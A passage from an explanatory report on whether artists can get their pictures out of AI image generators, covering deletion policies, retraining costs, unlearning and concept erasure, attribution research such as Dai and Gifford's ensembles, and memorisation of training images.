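| Meta's stored training data | May or may not remove the copy | Unknown |
| Data supplied to other developers | Depends on the contract | Mostly unknown |
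| Lists of image addresses, such as LAION-5B | Leaves a dead link | Documented |
| Image files that others have downloaded | Nothing | Documented for LAION-5B, though most holders are unknown |
| Models already trained | Nothing | Follows from how training works |
| Models that Meta has yet to train | Removes the supply of new posts, but older pictures depend on Meta's stored copies | Partly unknown |
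| Screenshots and uploads by other people | Nothing | Documented |

A major unknown is whether Meta removes deleted pictures from its stored training data. If Meta copied a picture into a training collection in March and reuses that collection unchanged, deleting the account in October will not keep the picture out of the next model. Meta knows which account each picture came from, so it could check its collections against live accounts more easily than an outside scraper could, but it has not told users whether it does.

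An artist who leaves Instagram stops adding pictures to Meta's supply of user posts, whether or not Meta deletes the old ones. Someone who would have posted 200 more paintings over the next four years withholds all 200, though some may still reach Meta through a crawler or a fan's upload.

LinkedIn is unusually direct about existing models. It tells users on its help pages that opting out does not affect training that has already taken place. Developers could in principle alter a finished model, but they rarely do.

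### Why developers rarely retrain a finished model

An engineer cannot find the fox picture in the weights and delete it, because training adjusted the same weights for every other picture too. The surest way to remove the fox picture's influence is to train a new model from scratch without it.

Retraining is expensive. The first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips, according to its developers' model card. At an assumed two dollars an hour, retraining it would cost 300,000 dollars, and today's leading models are probably far more expensive to train. If a thousand artists each asked for removal and the developer retrained after every request, the total would be 300 million dollars.

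The developer could also collect the thousand requests and retrain once, for 300,000 dollars. It would spend even less by applying them when it trains its next model, which it was going to pay for anyway. The extra cost would then mainly be finding the pictures and their duplicates. Cost is therefore a good reason not to retrain a model whenever somebody leaves, but it doesn't justify using the same pictures in the next model.

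Researchers also face the expense of retraining when they want to know what a group of images contributed to a model. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining a model once for each group left out, so 50 artistic styles would require 50 new models in addition to the original. The paper calls this impractical for large models. Even in its own tests with Stable Diffusion, the comparison models started from an already trained version rather than from scratch.

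A developer can plan for deletion. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes splitting the training data into separate parts, training a model on each and combining their answers. If an artist's picture is in one of ten equal parts, removing it means retraining only one model, on a tenth of the data. But each model learns from far fewer pictures, which can make the results worse. The developer also has to choose this design before training starts, so it doesn't help an artist whose work was used to train an ordinary model.

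### Unlearning and the removal of a style

Unlearning is a cheaper alternative. It changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data. Murata and colleagues describe a common approach, which gives the model a short period of further training with two aims:

$$L_{\text{unlearn}}=L_{\text{forget}}+\lambda L_{\text{preserve}}$$

$L_{\text{forget}}$ measures how far the model is from the desired change, and $L_{\text{preserve}}$ measures how much its other behaviour has shifted. $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L_{\text{preserve}}$. If it is low, the model may get worse at generating unrelated pictures, and if it is high, the model may barely forget.

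Suppose a developer wants the model to stop imitating a fictional watercolourist, Ada Finch. The software gives the network a noisy picture with the caption "a fox by Ada Finch", and the network estimates the noise at one point as −0.70. With the caption "a fox in watercolour", its estimate would be −0.50. The software uses −0.50 as the target for both captions, so the squared error for the Finch caption is 0.04, and it adjusts the weights to reduce that error. It also gives the network pictures unrelated to Finch. If the original model estimated 0.20 for a point on a photograph of a bridge and the altered model estimates 0.23, the preservation term adds a penalty of 0.0009. After many such steps, Finch's name should produce a generic watercolour, and bridges should look much as before.

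Murata and colleagues apply a version of this redirection to artistic styles. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images often used for tests, their unlearning approach was about a hundred times faster than retraining. They describe it as an approximation, not a certified way to delete data.

Some methods for removing an artist's style from a model need none of the artist's pictures. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota and colleagues start with a name, such as Van Gogh's, and train the model to move away from whatever that name normally produces. A developer who cannot find the artist's images can still use this method, but removing a style is different from removing pictures. If another model captioned the fox "a watercolour of a sleeping fox", without the artist's name, erasing the name does not specifically target what the generator learned from that picture.

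Researchers have also brought erased styles back. Pham and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested seven erasure methods. Without changing the altered models' weights, they searched for a new list of numbers that could stand in for a word in the caption. With the right list, the models again produced the material the methods were supposed to have removed. The search used example images of that material, so the examples may have supplied some of what came back. The experiment therefore doesn't measure exactly how much the models had kept, but it shows that someone with the weights and a few such images can undo the practical effect of erasure.

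That objection has less force against *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024). The paper took models that had undergone unlearning and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on images that seemed unrelated to the erased material. Some of the erased material returned. Since the new images did not supply it, the unlearning had most likely suppressed it without removing it. People often fine-tune public models for ordinary reasons, so they could undo an erasure without meaning to.

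*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between an altered model whose captions no longer guide it towards a style and one that has become less likely to produce the style under any circumstances. The researchers used several tests to tell these apart, including giving models part of a picture to continue. Weakening the link between name and style may be enough for an artist who objects to strangers typing their name into a generator, at least on a company's own website, where users cannot alter the weights. It does not satisfy an artist who wants their pictures out of the model.

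Publishing a model's weights creates another limit, because the developer can release a corrected version but cannot replace the copies people have already downloaded.

### An order to delete a model

Regulators can avoid the difficulties of unlearning by ordering a company to delete the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in a case against Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. The commission alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts but, until at least October 2019, had kept them indefinitely. The company had also used images from users' photos to develop face-recognition technology.

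A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, made final in 2021, required Everalbum to delete photos and videos from deactivated accounts, face data from users who had not given express consent, and the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. The commission did not require anyone to work out how much each photo had contributed to the models.

Like Ever's users, an artist who closes an Instagram account expects the company to remove their pictures. But the commission's case rested on claims that Everalbum had deceived people about face recognition and deletion. A regulator has weaker grounds for acting against a platform that discloses its AI training and makes no promise about finished models. Those grounds would be stronger if a company told departing users that it had deleted their pictures and then trained another model on them.

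## How much one image or one artist contributes to a model

If a generator would make almost the same images without an artist's pictures, keeping those pictures out of its training data respects the artist's refusal but does little to change what the generator can do.

### The arithmetic of scale

Stable Diffusion's weights fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file. Its developers trained it on selections from LAION-5B, including the 2.32 billion pictures with English captions. Dividing the first number by the second gives the average space per picture:

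$$\frac{3.44\times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes}}{2.32\times 10^{9}\ \text{pictures}}\approx 1.5\ \text{bytes per picture}$$

Counting only the 120 million pictures in the aesthetic selection raises the average to about 29 bytes per picture. One byte holds one letter of plain English text, so 29 bytes could store the caption "a fox asleep under a hedge" but not the picture itself. Even if a recognisable picture could fit in 1,000 bytes, about a hundredth of the size of an ordinary web image, the file would have room for only 3.4 million of them, or about one in 670 of the full training set. The model therefore can't hold most of its training pictures whole.

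The average doesn't rule out a few exceptions, such as memorised pictures. If the model used one gigabyte to store 10,000 pictures almost exactly, the remaining 2.44 gigabytes would still leave about 1.05 bytes for each of the others.

Pictures can still contribute to a model when the average number of bytes per picture is small. A model can learn roughly what a fox looks like from thousands of fox paintings, and there is no sensible way to divide the bytes of that knowledge among them. The calculation puts a limit on storage, but to measure a picture's effect on the results, researchers have to compare models trained with and without it.

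### The leave-one-out counterfactual

A leave-one-out counterfactual is the image a model would have produced had one source been missing from its training set. A source can be a single picture or everything by one artist. The direct way to obtain this image is to train one model on the full collection and another on the collection without that source. Both models then get the same caption and the same starting noise. If $y$ is the original image and $y_{-i}$ is the image made without source $i$, the effect of removing the source is:

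$$\Delta_i=\left\|\,y-y_{-i}\,\right\|$$

The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences at every point. A large result means the source visibly changed this image.

The two training runs also have to use the same random numbers. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model retrained with different random numbers generates different images even if the training data is unchanged. When Dai and Gifford retrained models for their tests, they kept the initial weights and the order of the pictures the same, and replaced the removed image with an all-black one.

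*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) calls it computationally prohibitive to retrain a model without each training example in turn. At the earlier estimate of $300,000 to retrain the first Stable Diffusion, doing this for all 2.32 billion images would cost about $700 trillion. Removing one artist at a time would require fewer retrained models, but doing so for a million artists would still cost $300 billion.

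### Removing a source by switching off part of a model

Dai and Gifford, who worked together at MIT, found a much cheaper approach. They described it in their 2024 preprint and published a larger study in *Nature Communications* in August 2026, *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*. Instead of one model they build an ensemble, a group of complete diffusion models that each train on a different part of the collection. At every step of generation, each member estimates the noise in the picture, and the ensemble uses the average:

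$$\hat\epsilon=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\epsilon_k$$

$K$ is the set of members switched on, $|K|$ is how many there are, and $\epsilon_k$ is the estimate from member $k$. To remove an artist, the researchers switch off every member that trained on the artist's work and generate the picture again from the same noise.

It is difficult to remove one artist without also removing others. Dai and Gifford give each source a codeword, a row of ones and zeros that determines which members train on it. Every codeword has the same number of ones. With four members and two ones per codeword, there are six possible codewords, enough for six artists.

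| Artist | Codeword | Members that train on the artist's work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 and 2 |
| B | 1010 | 1 and 3 |
| C | 1001 | 1 and 4 |
| D | 0110 | 2 and 3 |
| E | 0101 | 2 and 4 |
| F | 0011 | 3 and 4 |

To remove artist A, the researchers switch off members 1 and 2. Member 3 has trained on B, D and F, and member 4 on C, E and F, so the other five artists are still represented. Any of the six artists can be removed in the same way.

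Suppose at one point in the picture the four members estimate the noise as −0.70, −0.66, −0.74 and −0.62. The average is −0.68. Removing A means switching off members 1 and 2, which leaves the average at this point unchanged. Removing B means switching off members 1 and 3, which moves the average to −0.64. Generation takes many steps, and small differences like this may build up or fade before the picture is finished.

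The method needs codewords of equal weight. If a seventh artist had the codeword 1000, only member 1 would have seen that artist's work, and removing A would remove the seventh artist too. When every artist has exactly two members, switching off A's pair leaves every other artist with at least one member, because no two artists share a codeword.

An ensemble can cover many sources with few members. With $n$ members, half of them assigned to each source, the number of available codewords is:

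$$\binom{n}{n/2}$$

This gives 6 combinations for an ensemble of four members and 705,432 for one of 22, the size of most ensembles in the preprint. An ensemble of 22 could therefore remove any one picture from a collection of 50,000. Doing the same by retraining would take 50,001 models.

One drawback, as Murata and colleagues note, is that the ensemble shrinks with every removal. In the example, an ensemble rebuilt without A would have four members, with two trained on each remaining artist. Switching off the members trained on A leaves only two, with B, C, D and E each covered by just one. Part of any change in the picture may therefore come from losing half the ensemble. This would tend to exaggerate A's influence, so it is unlikely to explain a finding that individual artists matter very little.

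### What happened as the training sets grew

Dai and Gifford summarise the result for each generated image with its counterfactual radius, the largest change that removing any single source can cause:

$$r=\max_i\,\Delta_i$$

If removing each of six artists in turn changed an image by 3, 5, 2, 41, 4 and 3, its radius would be 41, the largest change, and the fourth artist would clearly have mattered. If all six changes were too small to see, no single artist could be called responsible for the image.

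MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) reports that the published study used 24 ensembles, trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. The generated images looked about as good as those from 24 ordinary diffusion models trained on the same data, although the ensembles did poorly when data was scarce. The radius shrank as the training set grew. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay. It followed an inverse power law:

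$$r\approx c\,N^{-a}$$

$N$ is the number of training images, and $c$ and $a$ are constants estimated from the results. Under such a law, multiplying the data by ten always divides the radius by the same factor. If $a$ were 0.3 (an invented value), ten times as much data would halve the radius, and a thousand times as much would cut it to an eighth. The radius keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

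The researchers also tried removing all of an artist's work. One ensemble learned from MetFaces, a set of faces from museum artworks by 744 artists, and another learned from 50,000 artworks by 2,108 artists in the ArtBench collection. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a critical reading from the photo-licensing trade, describes an example from each. One image from the MetFaces ensemble most closely resembled a painting from the 1400s, thought to be by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. The generated image changed a great deal when the researchers removed all of Campin's work. An image from the ArtBench ensemble stayed essentially the same when they removed everything by Thomas Jones.

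Not every image from the smaller collection depended so heavily on one artist. *When AI art has no author* (Gordon, 2026), the MIT News version of the same article, shows a portrait generated from the work of the 744 artists alongside more than 200 almost identical versions, each leaving out one artist. The power law describes the average radius, so within the same model an artist can be essential to one image and irrelevant to another.

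Dai and Gifford tested several other explanations for the decay. It might have occurred only because each picture is a smaller share of a larger training set, so they removed the same share of pictures from sets of every size. The radius still shrank as the sets grew. The result also held for text-prompted models and with four measures of similarity.

The researchers trained 1,282 separate models to check that ensembles weren't producing the effect, and found the same decay. According to Kaptur, they trained these models on small sets of handwritten digits. The check supports the method but doesn't confirm the size of the effect for paintings or large collections.

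The study also casts doubt on the common practice of guessing which pictures influenced an output by looking for the most similar one. In a preprint test with only 384 training pictures, Dai and Gifford generated 1,024 images and compared the eight most similar training pictures with the eight most influential. The two lists shared at least one picture for 283 images when they measured influence by retraining models, and for 272 when they measured it by switching off ensemble members, compared with about 159 expected by chance. Similarity was therefore a weak clue in small collections. In the published study, its error rate in picking the source rose towards 100% as the training sets grew.

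An artist who finds a generated fox that looks like their own can't conclude that their picture caused the resemblance, because the model may have learned the same pose and colours from other training pictures. But the artist's picture may still have been in the training set, and the model may have learned from it too.

Dai and Gifford conjecture that influence fades because large collections contain the same information many times. If so, removing duplicates, which developers do partly to reduce memorisation, might make the remaining pictures more influential. One of thousands of fox painters would have little effect on the model, but someone who paints a subject nobody else does could have a large one.

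### From 160,000 images to a billion

Several reports of the study went further than its results. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* says that even if an output looks exactly like an artist's work, removing that work would leave the output the same. This can't be true in general, since Kaptur notes that Dai and Gifford acknowledge that commercial models reproduce near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs. "Same" is also too strong, because in one preprint experiment with digits made only of black and white pixels, all but 14 of 3,731 generated images changed by at least one pixel under at least one removal. In ordinary colour pictures, the changes usually remain but become too small to notice.

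Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) gives the example of a model that might still produce something like a Picasso after all of his work was removed from the training data. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Yavuz (2026) asked Dai a similar question about David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash*. Dai called the scenario speculative but said traces of the painting elsewhere in the data, such as parodies, might be enough. Kaptur similarly objects that removing a file doesn't remove the work, which survives in reproductions, crops and descriptions. An artist who deletes one post while six copies remain elsewhere has not carried out the removal that the study describes.

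Commercial image generators now train on more than a billion pictures, over 6,000 times as many as Dai and Gifford's largest training set. That set was only about 640 times the size of their smallest, so applying their power law to a commercial model extends it over a wider range than they tested. The result also depends on the exponent. Going from 162,770 pictures to a billion would reduce the radius to about 7% of its value with an exponent of 0.3, but only to about 42% with 0.1. In their preprint, they extrapolated to 100 million pictures and predicted a radius of about 7, which their sample images suggest would be very hard to see.

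The largest collection was of celebrity photographs, and the largest art collection had 50,000 works. These collections are also less varied than the web. A billion web pictures might include millions of cats but only a dozen examples of a particular regional embroidery technique, and the number of similar pictures matters more to the embroiderer than the total. A prompt that names an artist may also draw on a much smaller part of the training set than one that asks for "a watercolour".

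Even so, the trend held across the tests, and there is no obvious reason for it to reverse in larger collections. Removing one typical artist from a billion-picture training set would probably leave most outputs almost unchanged. This supports the claim that one person's departure changes little in what a generator can do. The evidence is weaker for artists with rare subjects, and it doesn't settle what happens when several artists leave.

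### Two artists who can replace each other

Dai and Gifford acknowledge in the preprint that they did not study the effect of removing several sources together. Removing all the artists in a collection could affect a model substantially even if removing any one of them would not.

Suppose only two artists in a training set, the fictional Ada Finch and Ben Moss, paint moonlit foxes in a particular blue wash, and either artist's pictures are enough for the model to learn how. The model scores 1 if it can make such a picture and 0 if it can't.

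| Artists in the training set | Score |
|---|---|
| Finch and Moss | 1 |
| Finch only | 1 |
| Moss only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing only Finch's images or only Moss's doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 1. The two separate effects add up to 0, which would suggest that the artists contributed nothing, even though the model learned the blue wash entirely from them.

Murata and colleagues produced this effect in a real generator in November 2026. They started with SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, and gave it nine small add-ons, each trained only on pictures from one source. Four of the sources were virtual artists and five were invented characters, so the experiment used no living artist's work. The researchers then added near-duplicates of two characters. The model could still draw each character after they removed either the original or its near-duplicate,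 but not after they removed both. Removing one also reduced the model's ability to account for the generated picture by less than half as much as removing both.

The virtual artists could also substitute for each other, without having to be near-duplicates. Two artists covered each subject, and when the researchers removed one, the other usually took over. Removing an unrelated source barely changed the image, and starting from different random noise changed it much more. Each source had its own add-on, so one source probably mattered more here than it would in a pool of a billion pictures. The experiment doesn't show how often sources substitute for each other in commercial models.

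The Shapley value, a method of dividing credit from cooperative game theory, avoids giving everybody zero. It considers every order in which the artists could join the training set and averages how much each adds on arrival. If Finch joins first, she adds 1 and Moss then adds 0. If Moss joins first, the numbers are reversed. Each therefore receives 0.5, and the two values add up to the whole effect. With 1,000 interchangeable artists, each would receive 0.001.

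Both calculations are valid, but they suit different decisions. Leave-one-out is the right measure for Finch if she is considering leaving while Moss's pictures stay. The Shapley value is a rule for sharing credit, and its fairness has to be justified. It also takes a lot of computation, because it requires a result for every possible combination of artists. For ten artists, that means training 1,024 models or approximating them with less computation, which the separate add-ons make possible.

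If Finch and Moss leave together, the model loses the blue wash, but if 10,000 other artists paint the same way, losing those two changes almost nothing, and a much larger group would have to leave for the model to lose it. Dai told Yavuz that the model obviously wouldn't exist if every artwork were removed from the training set. Yavuz replied that such a global withdrawal is unlikely and that developers would still have public domain works.

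### Whether taking more should mean owing less

Gifford regards the results as evidence that these models create new pictures rather than simply copying their training images. According to MIT, he says the results raise questions about fair use, whether anyone can hold copyright in the outputs, and how to compensate artists when an output doesn't depend on any particular work. He also thinks companies should redesign their models to show that outputs do not derive from individual people or works. Most existing generators have no built-in way to switch off every part trained on one artist's work, so they can't easily show this.

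James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, focuses on how a court could use reliable attribution as evidence of whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence. He takes the study as a reason to expect that attribution will fail for the models people care about, and that courts and technologists will have to assess copying in other ways. His reading is narrower than Gifford's and better supported by the experiments. A picture isn't necessarily original just because a method cannot identify who influenced it.

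Many artists will object that a company should not owe less because it took more. Dai acknowledged this problem to Yavuz, saying "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". Suppose one developer trains on the work of 1,000 artists without permission and another on the work of a million. If a developer's debt to each artist depended on how much the outputs would change without that artist's work, the second developer would probably owe each artist less, and might owe nothing to anybody.

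Kaptur argues that the study gives developers a way to use scale as a defence. A developer could generate many images, measure how much each depends on any one source, and keep only those below a chosen threshold. It could then argue that none of the remaining images required access to a particular artist's work. The developer would still have copied that work to train the model, so the filter would not show whether the training was acceptable.

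One can defend the leave-one-out test as a test for claims over outputs. If a model learned what foxes look like from a million paintings, it would be strange for each painter to claim every fox it produces. This is a good reply to one artist's claim over one picture, but it doesn't cover the claim that the company should have asked before training. Yavuz likewise notes that a developer could still be liable for how it trained the model. The test is also inadequate for a collective claim, because the two-artist example shows that artists whose individual effects are zero can have a large joint effect.

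### Other ways to estimate influence

Attribution means working out which training images influenced a given output, and by how much. Most methods try to do this for an existing model without building an ensemble. They estimate different things, so high scores from two methods may not mean the same thing.

Influence functions are a common starting point. They estimate how the weights would have moved if one training image had counted for slightly less, and then how that movement would have affected a chosen measure of the output:

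$$I_i=g_V^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

$g_i$ describes how changes to the weights would affect the error on training image $i$, and $g_V$ how they would affect the measure of the output. $H$ describes how sharply the total error curves as the weights change. Suppose a model has only one weight, with $g_i$ = 0.2, $H$ = 4 and $g_V$ = 3. Ignoring conventions about signs and dataset size, the estimated shift in the weight is 0.2 ÷ 4 = 0.05, and the influence is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. The calculation assumes that the effect is proportional to the change, which is reasonable for tiny changes but less so for removing an artist's whole portfolio. Real models have millions or billions of weights, so researchers also have to approximate $H$.

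Many methods for tracing a generated picture to its training images measure changes in training error, which may not match changes in the picture. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) propose a different method, TID, in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*. TID estimates, without retraining, how removing a training image would change the model's predictions at noisy versions of the finished picture. They also trained a small companion model, TIDE, to reproduce TID's rankings. TIDE can attribute a picture in milliseconds, faster than the generator can make one. To check the rankings, they retrained models on reduced versions of three image collections. TID outperformed the best unlearning-based methods on two of them, and TIDE kept most of TID's accuracy.

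An artist usually has many pictures, and adding up their separate scores can be misleading for the same reason as with Finch and Moss. GUDA, the unlearning method for groups of images, instead makes a copy of the model that has approximately forgotten one group, then compares how well the original and the copy account for a generated picture. The group receives a high score if the copy does much worse.

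Murata and colleagues checked GUDA against models that had each been retrained without one group of training images. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures fall into ten classes, GUDA and retraining agreed on the most influential class for 72.7% of generated images. The figure was 71.6% for the best influence-style method and 66.2% for a method based on visual similarity. With 16 artistic styles in Stable Diffusion, agreement fell to 45.6% for GUDA and 33.8% for similarity. Guessing would match retraining about 6% of the time, so GUDA is informative, but its result still differed from retraining for more than half of the images.

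The newer approach from Murata and colleagues uses a separate add-on for each source. Deleting an add-on gives exactly the model that the same procedure would have built without that source, not an estimate of it. For this to hold, the rule that combines the add-ons can't learn from all the sources together, because a removed source would then still influence it. In every case the researchers tested, the model after removal gave bit-for-bit the same outputs as a model assembled separately from the remaining add-ons. The guarantee doesn't cover SDXL itself, which had already learned from a very large collection of pictures before anyone added the sources.

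| Method | What it estimates | How researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity | Which training pictures look most like the output | Comparison with actual removals, which often point to a different source |
| Influence functions | The effect of giving one image slightly less weight | Comparison with retrained models |
| TID and TIDE | The change in the model's predictions around the output | Retraining on three image collections |
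| GUDA | How much harder the output is to account for without a group | Models retrained without each group |
| Dai and Gifford's ensembles | The output without one source, from a smaller ensemble | 1,282 separately trained models |
| Separate add-ons | The exact output without one or more sources | Bit-for-bit comparison with separately assembled models |

Accurate attribution would be compatible with attribution decay. A method could correctly rank the 2,108 artists in ArtBench by their influence on a picture even if removing the top-ranked artist's work from the training data would make no visible difference. If a company converted the scores into percentages, the percentages would add up to 100% however small the individual effects were. An artist with a 3% share might reasonably expect 3% of a payment, but the share doesn't mean that 3% of the picture would vanish without their work.

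Developers can also prepare for attribution before they train a model. *ProMark* (Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues, 2024) embeds watermarks in the training images so that generated pictures can later be linked to particular artists, styles or objects. Kaptur concludes more generally that any useful record has to exist before training, such as a signed list of what the developer licensed and what it took. Such a list could show that the fox picture was in the training set, but not how much it contributed to the model. An artist outside the company can rarely establish that a picture was included by studying the model's outputs.

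## Memorised images and copied styles

An output can show that a picture was in the training set if it is a near-copy and nobody gave the model that picture as a reference image. Near-copies are an exception to Dai and Gifford's finding that one source usually has little effect on what a large model generates. A model may also imitate an artist when a prompt names them, if it trained on enough of their pictures. Someone who has saved a few of an artist's pictures can use a model to imitate that artist even if it never trained on their work.

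### Why a model memorises some pictures

A network's best guess at the clean picture is an average of all the pictures that could have produced the noisy mixture. In that average, a picture counts once for every copy in the training set:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{\sum_i n_i\,w_i\,x_i}{\sum_i n_i\,w_i}$$

$x_i$ is one of the distinct training pictures, $n_i$ is its number of copies, and $w_i$ is how well it fits the noisy mixture and the caption. Suppose the fox watercolour has a value of 0.60 at one point, and 20 other fox pictures, which average −0.20 there, fit equally well. With one copy of the watercolour, the best guess is −0.16, close to the other pictures' average. With 100 copies, it is 0.47. Removing a little noise then leaves an image closer to the watercolour than to the other foxes. This gives the watercolour more weight at the next step, and the process can end in a near-copy.

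A very unusual picture can have the same effect without duplicates. If nothing else fits the caption and the mixture, every other $w_i$ is close to zero and the best guess is the unusual picture itself. But a network that trains on a picture only once or twice may never get close to that best guess. A network that always matched the best guess exactly would end up copying a training picture every time, so models can make new pictures only because they approximate it.

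### Extracting pictures from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

The best-known test of memorisation comes from Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which later papers usually cite under the name of another of its authors, Nicholas Carlini. The researchers tried to recover training pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by giving it captions from its own training set. They measured the distance between a generated picture $a$ and a training picture $b$ as follows:

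$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(a_j-b_j)^2}$$

Here $m$ is the number of values in each picture, and the scale runs from 0 to 1. Two pictures that differ by 0.15 at every point are 0.15 apart. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02. The researchers counted a training picture as extracted if the model produced a picture within 0.15 of it.

The researchers used CLIP to find the 350,000 training pictures with the most near-duplicates, then generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally produces different pictures, so when at least ten of the 500 came out almost identical, they suspected memorisation and compared the result with the original. They found 94 matches by the distance rule, and checking the 1,000 strongest candidates by eye brought the total to 109.

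The researchers extracted 109 pictures, about one in 3,200 of those they tried, and they had picked the ones most likely to work. Most of the 109 had at least 100 near-copies in the training set. Because the search concentrated on heavily duplicated pictures, we can infer little from it about a picture with 20 copies. It may also have missed some memorised pictures, since the researchers made only 500 attempts per caption. Of the extracted pictures, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, 17% were products for sale and 14% were logos or posters. The remaining dozen or so were other art or graphics.

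Nasr and colleagues also tested Imagen, Google's generator, and searched both models for memorised images that were unlike anything else in the training set.

| Model | Training pictures tested | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 350,000 most duplicated | 109 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10,000 most unusual | 0 |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 |

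The three unusual pictures from Imagen each appeared only once in its training data, so posting a picture in a single place doesn't fully protect it from memorisation. The researchers attribute the difference between the models to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller training set. In separate tests with small models, each trained on half of CIFAR-10, they recovered 1,280 pictures, or 2.5% of the whole collection. They also found that a model's training images became easier to identify as the pictures it generated improved.

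### Memorisation in later models

Removing duplicates before training helps prevent memorisation. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety research, describes a clear link between how often a picture appears in the training data and how often researchers can extract it. But the result depends on how the software defines a duplicate. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4 with far less computation than Nasr and colleagues had needed. Some were what Webster calls template verbatims, which reproduce most of a training picture but vary part of it. These appeared even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates.

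Suppose a print shop photographs 300 different prints in the same frame on the same wall. A filter may keep all the photographs because they differ, and a model could then memorise the frame and the wall. If the shop sells mugs, cushions and bags with the fox on them, the artwork repeats instead of the background, but the filter may still treat each product photograph as a separate picture.

Signatures also repeat across otherwise different pictures. In *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well*, May (2026) reports that ChatGPT put real cartoonists' names on fake *New Yorker* cartoons, including one with Brendan Loper's "BLOPER" signature. A model could learn a signature like this without memorising any one cartoon, much as early versions of Stable Diffusion learned watermarks. The signature doesn't prove that the model learned it in training, because a chatbot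 may also have access to pictures from a web search or the user.

Memorisation is still a concern in 2026. *MGI* (2026), a conference paper on telling training pictures from generated ones, includes models that reproduce near-duplicates of their training data. It also finds that existing tests for whether a picture was in the training set systematically misclassify a model's own outputs as training pictures. An artist who runs such a test on a suspicious picture could therefore get a false positive. The paper proposes a better method, but it combines signals from two parts of the generator, so it would be hard to use on a model available only through a website. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier methods of extracting memorised images also relied on help such as known captions, access to the training set or several models trained on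 different parts of it.

The rates from 2023 are a poor guide to today's generators. Larger models can memorise more, while removing duplicates and training on each picture only once or twice, as Zeng and colleagues did, should reduce memorisation. Developers may also block near-copies before users see them. At Kaptur's figure of about one near-copy per million outputs, any one user would rarely get one, but a company that generates billions of pictures would produce thousands.

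An artist whose work people repost widely is the most exposed to memorisation and gains the least from deleting an account. If 300 copies of the fox are online, deleting the Instagram post leaves 299, and the formula above gives almost the same best guess for either number. A developer who removes duplicates properly would help this artist far more than the artist could alone. If a picture exists on only one page, deleting it before anyone collects it prevents memorisation, but that picture was much less likely to be memorised anyway.

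### How many pictures a model needs to imitate a style

Typing "a painting in the style of" and an artist's name into a generator only sometimes produces a convincing imitation. In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) tried to find the imitation threshold, the smallest number of an artist's pictures that a training set must contain for a model to imitate the artist recognisably.

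The direct way would be to train one model with ten pictures by an artist, another with 100, and so on. The researchers estimate that even an efficient search of this kind could cost $10 million. Instead, they took existing models with public training data and compared artists with different numbers of pictures in that data. They studied 400 classical and 400 modern artists, and used the same method for the faces of celebrities and politicians.

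To count an artist's pictures, the researchers searched the captions for the artist's name and used software to check that each picture matched the artist's work. Across artists and faces, only about 60% of the pictures passed. The researchers could download only 74% of the pictures they looked for because the other links no longer worked, which gives a rough idea of how fast a list like LAION's decays. They then had each model generate 1,000 pictures per artist and used a model that specialises in comparing styles to score how closely these resembled the artist's training pictures.

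Finally, they sorted the artists by picture count and looked for the point where the scores jumped. Suppose six artists have 20, 60, 150, 250, 400 and 900 pictures, and their imitations score 0.21, 0.19, 0.22, 0.48, 0.51 and 0.55. The jump comes after the third artist, so the threshold lies between 150 and 250 pictures. With 400 artists, the estimate is more precise.

| Model | Training collection | Threshold, classical artists | Threshold, modern artists |
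|---|---|---|---|
| An early latent diffusion model | LAION-400M | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | English part of LAION-5B | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | English part of LAION-5B | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 330 | 292 |

The thresholds for faces ranged from 284 to 626. All these thresholds are tiny compared with collections of hundreds of millions or billions of pictures. They are compatible with Dai and Gifford's result, because naming an artist in a prompt makes the output depend far more on that artist's pictures.

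The researchers checked the scores with an art expert, who rated imitations of 20 artists without using the software. The expert's judgement of whether the imitation had succeeded agreed with the threshold for 19 of the 20. This is encouraging, but it is one person's opinion of a small sample. They also fine-tuned a model on subjects it had never trained on. It needed about 250 pictures of each, close to the 234 they had estimated for that model.

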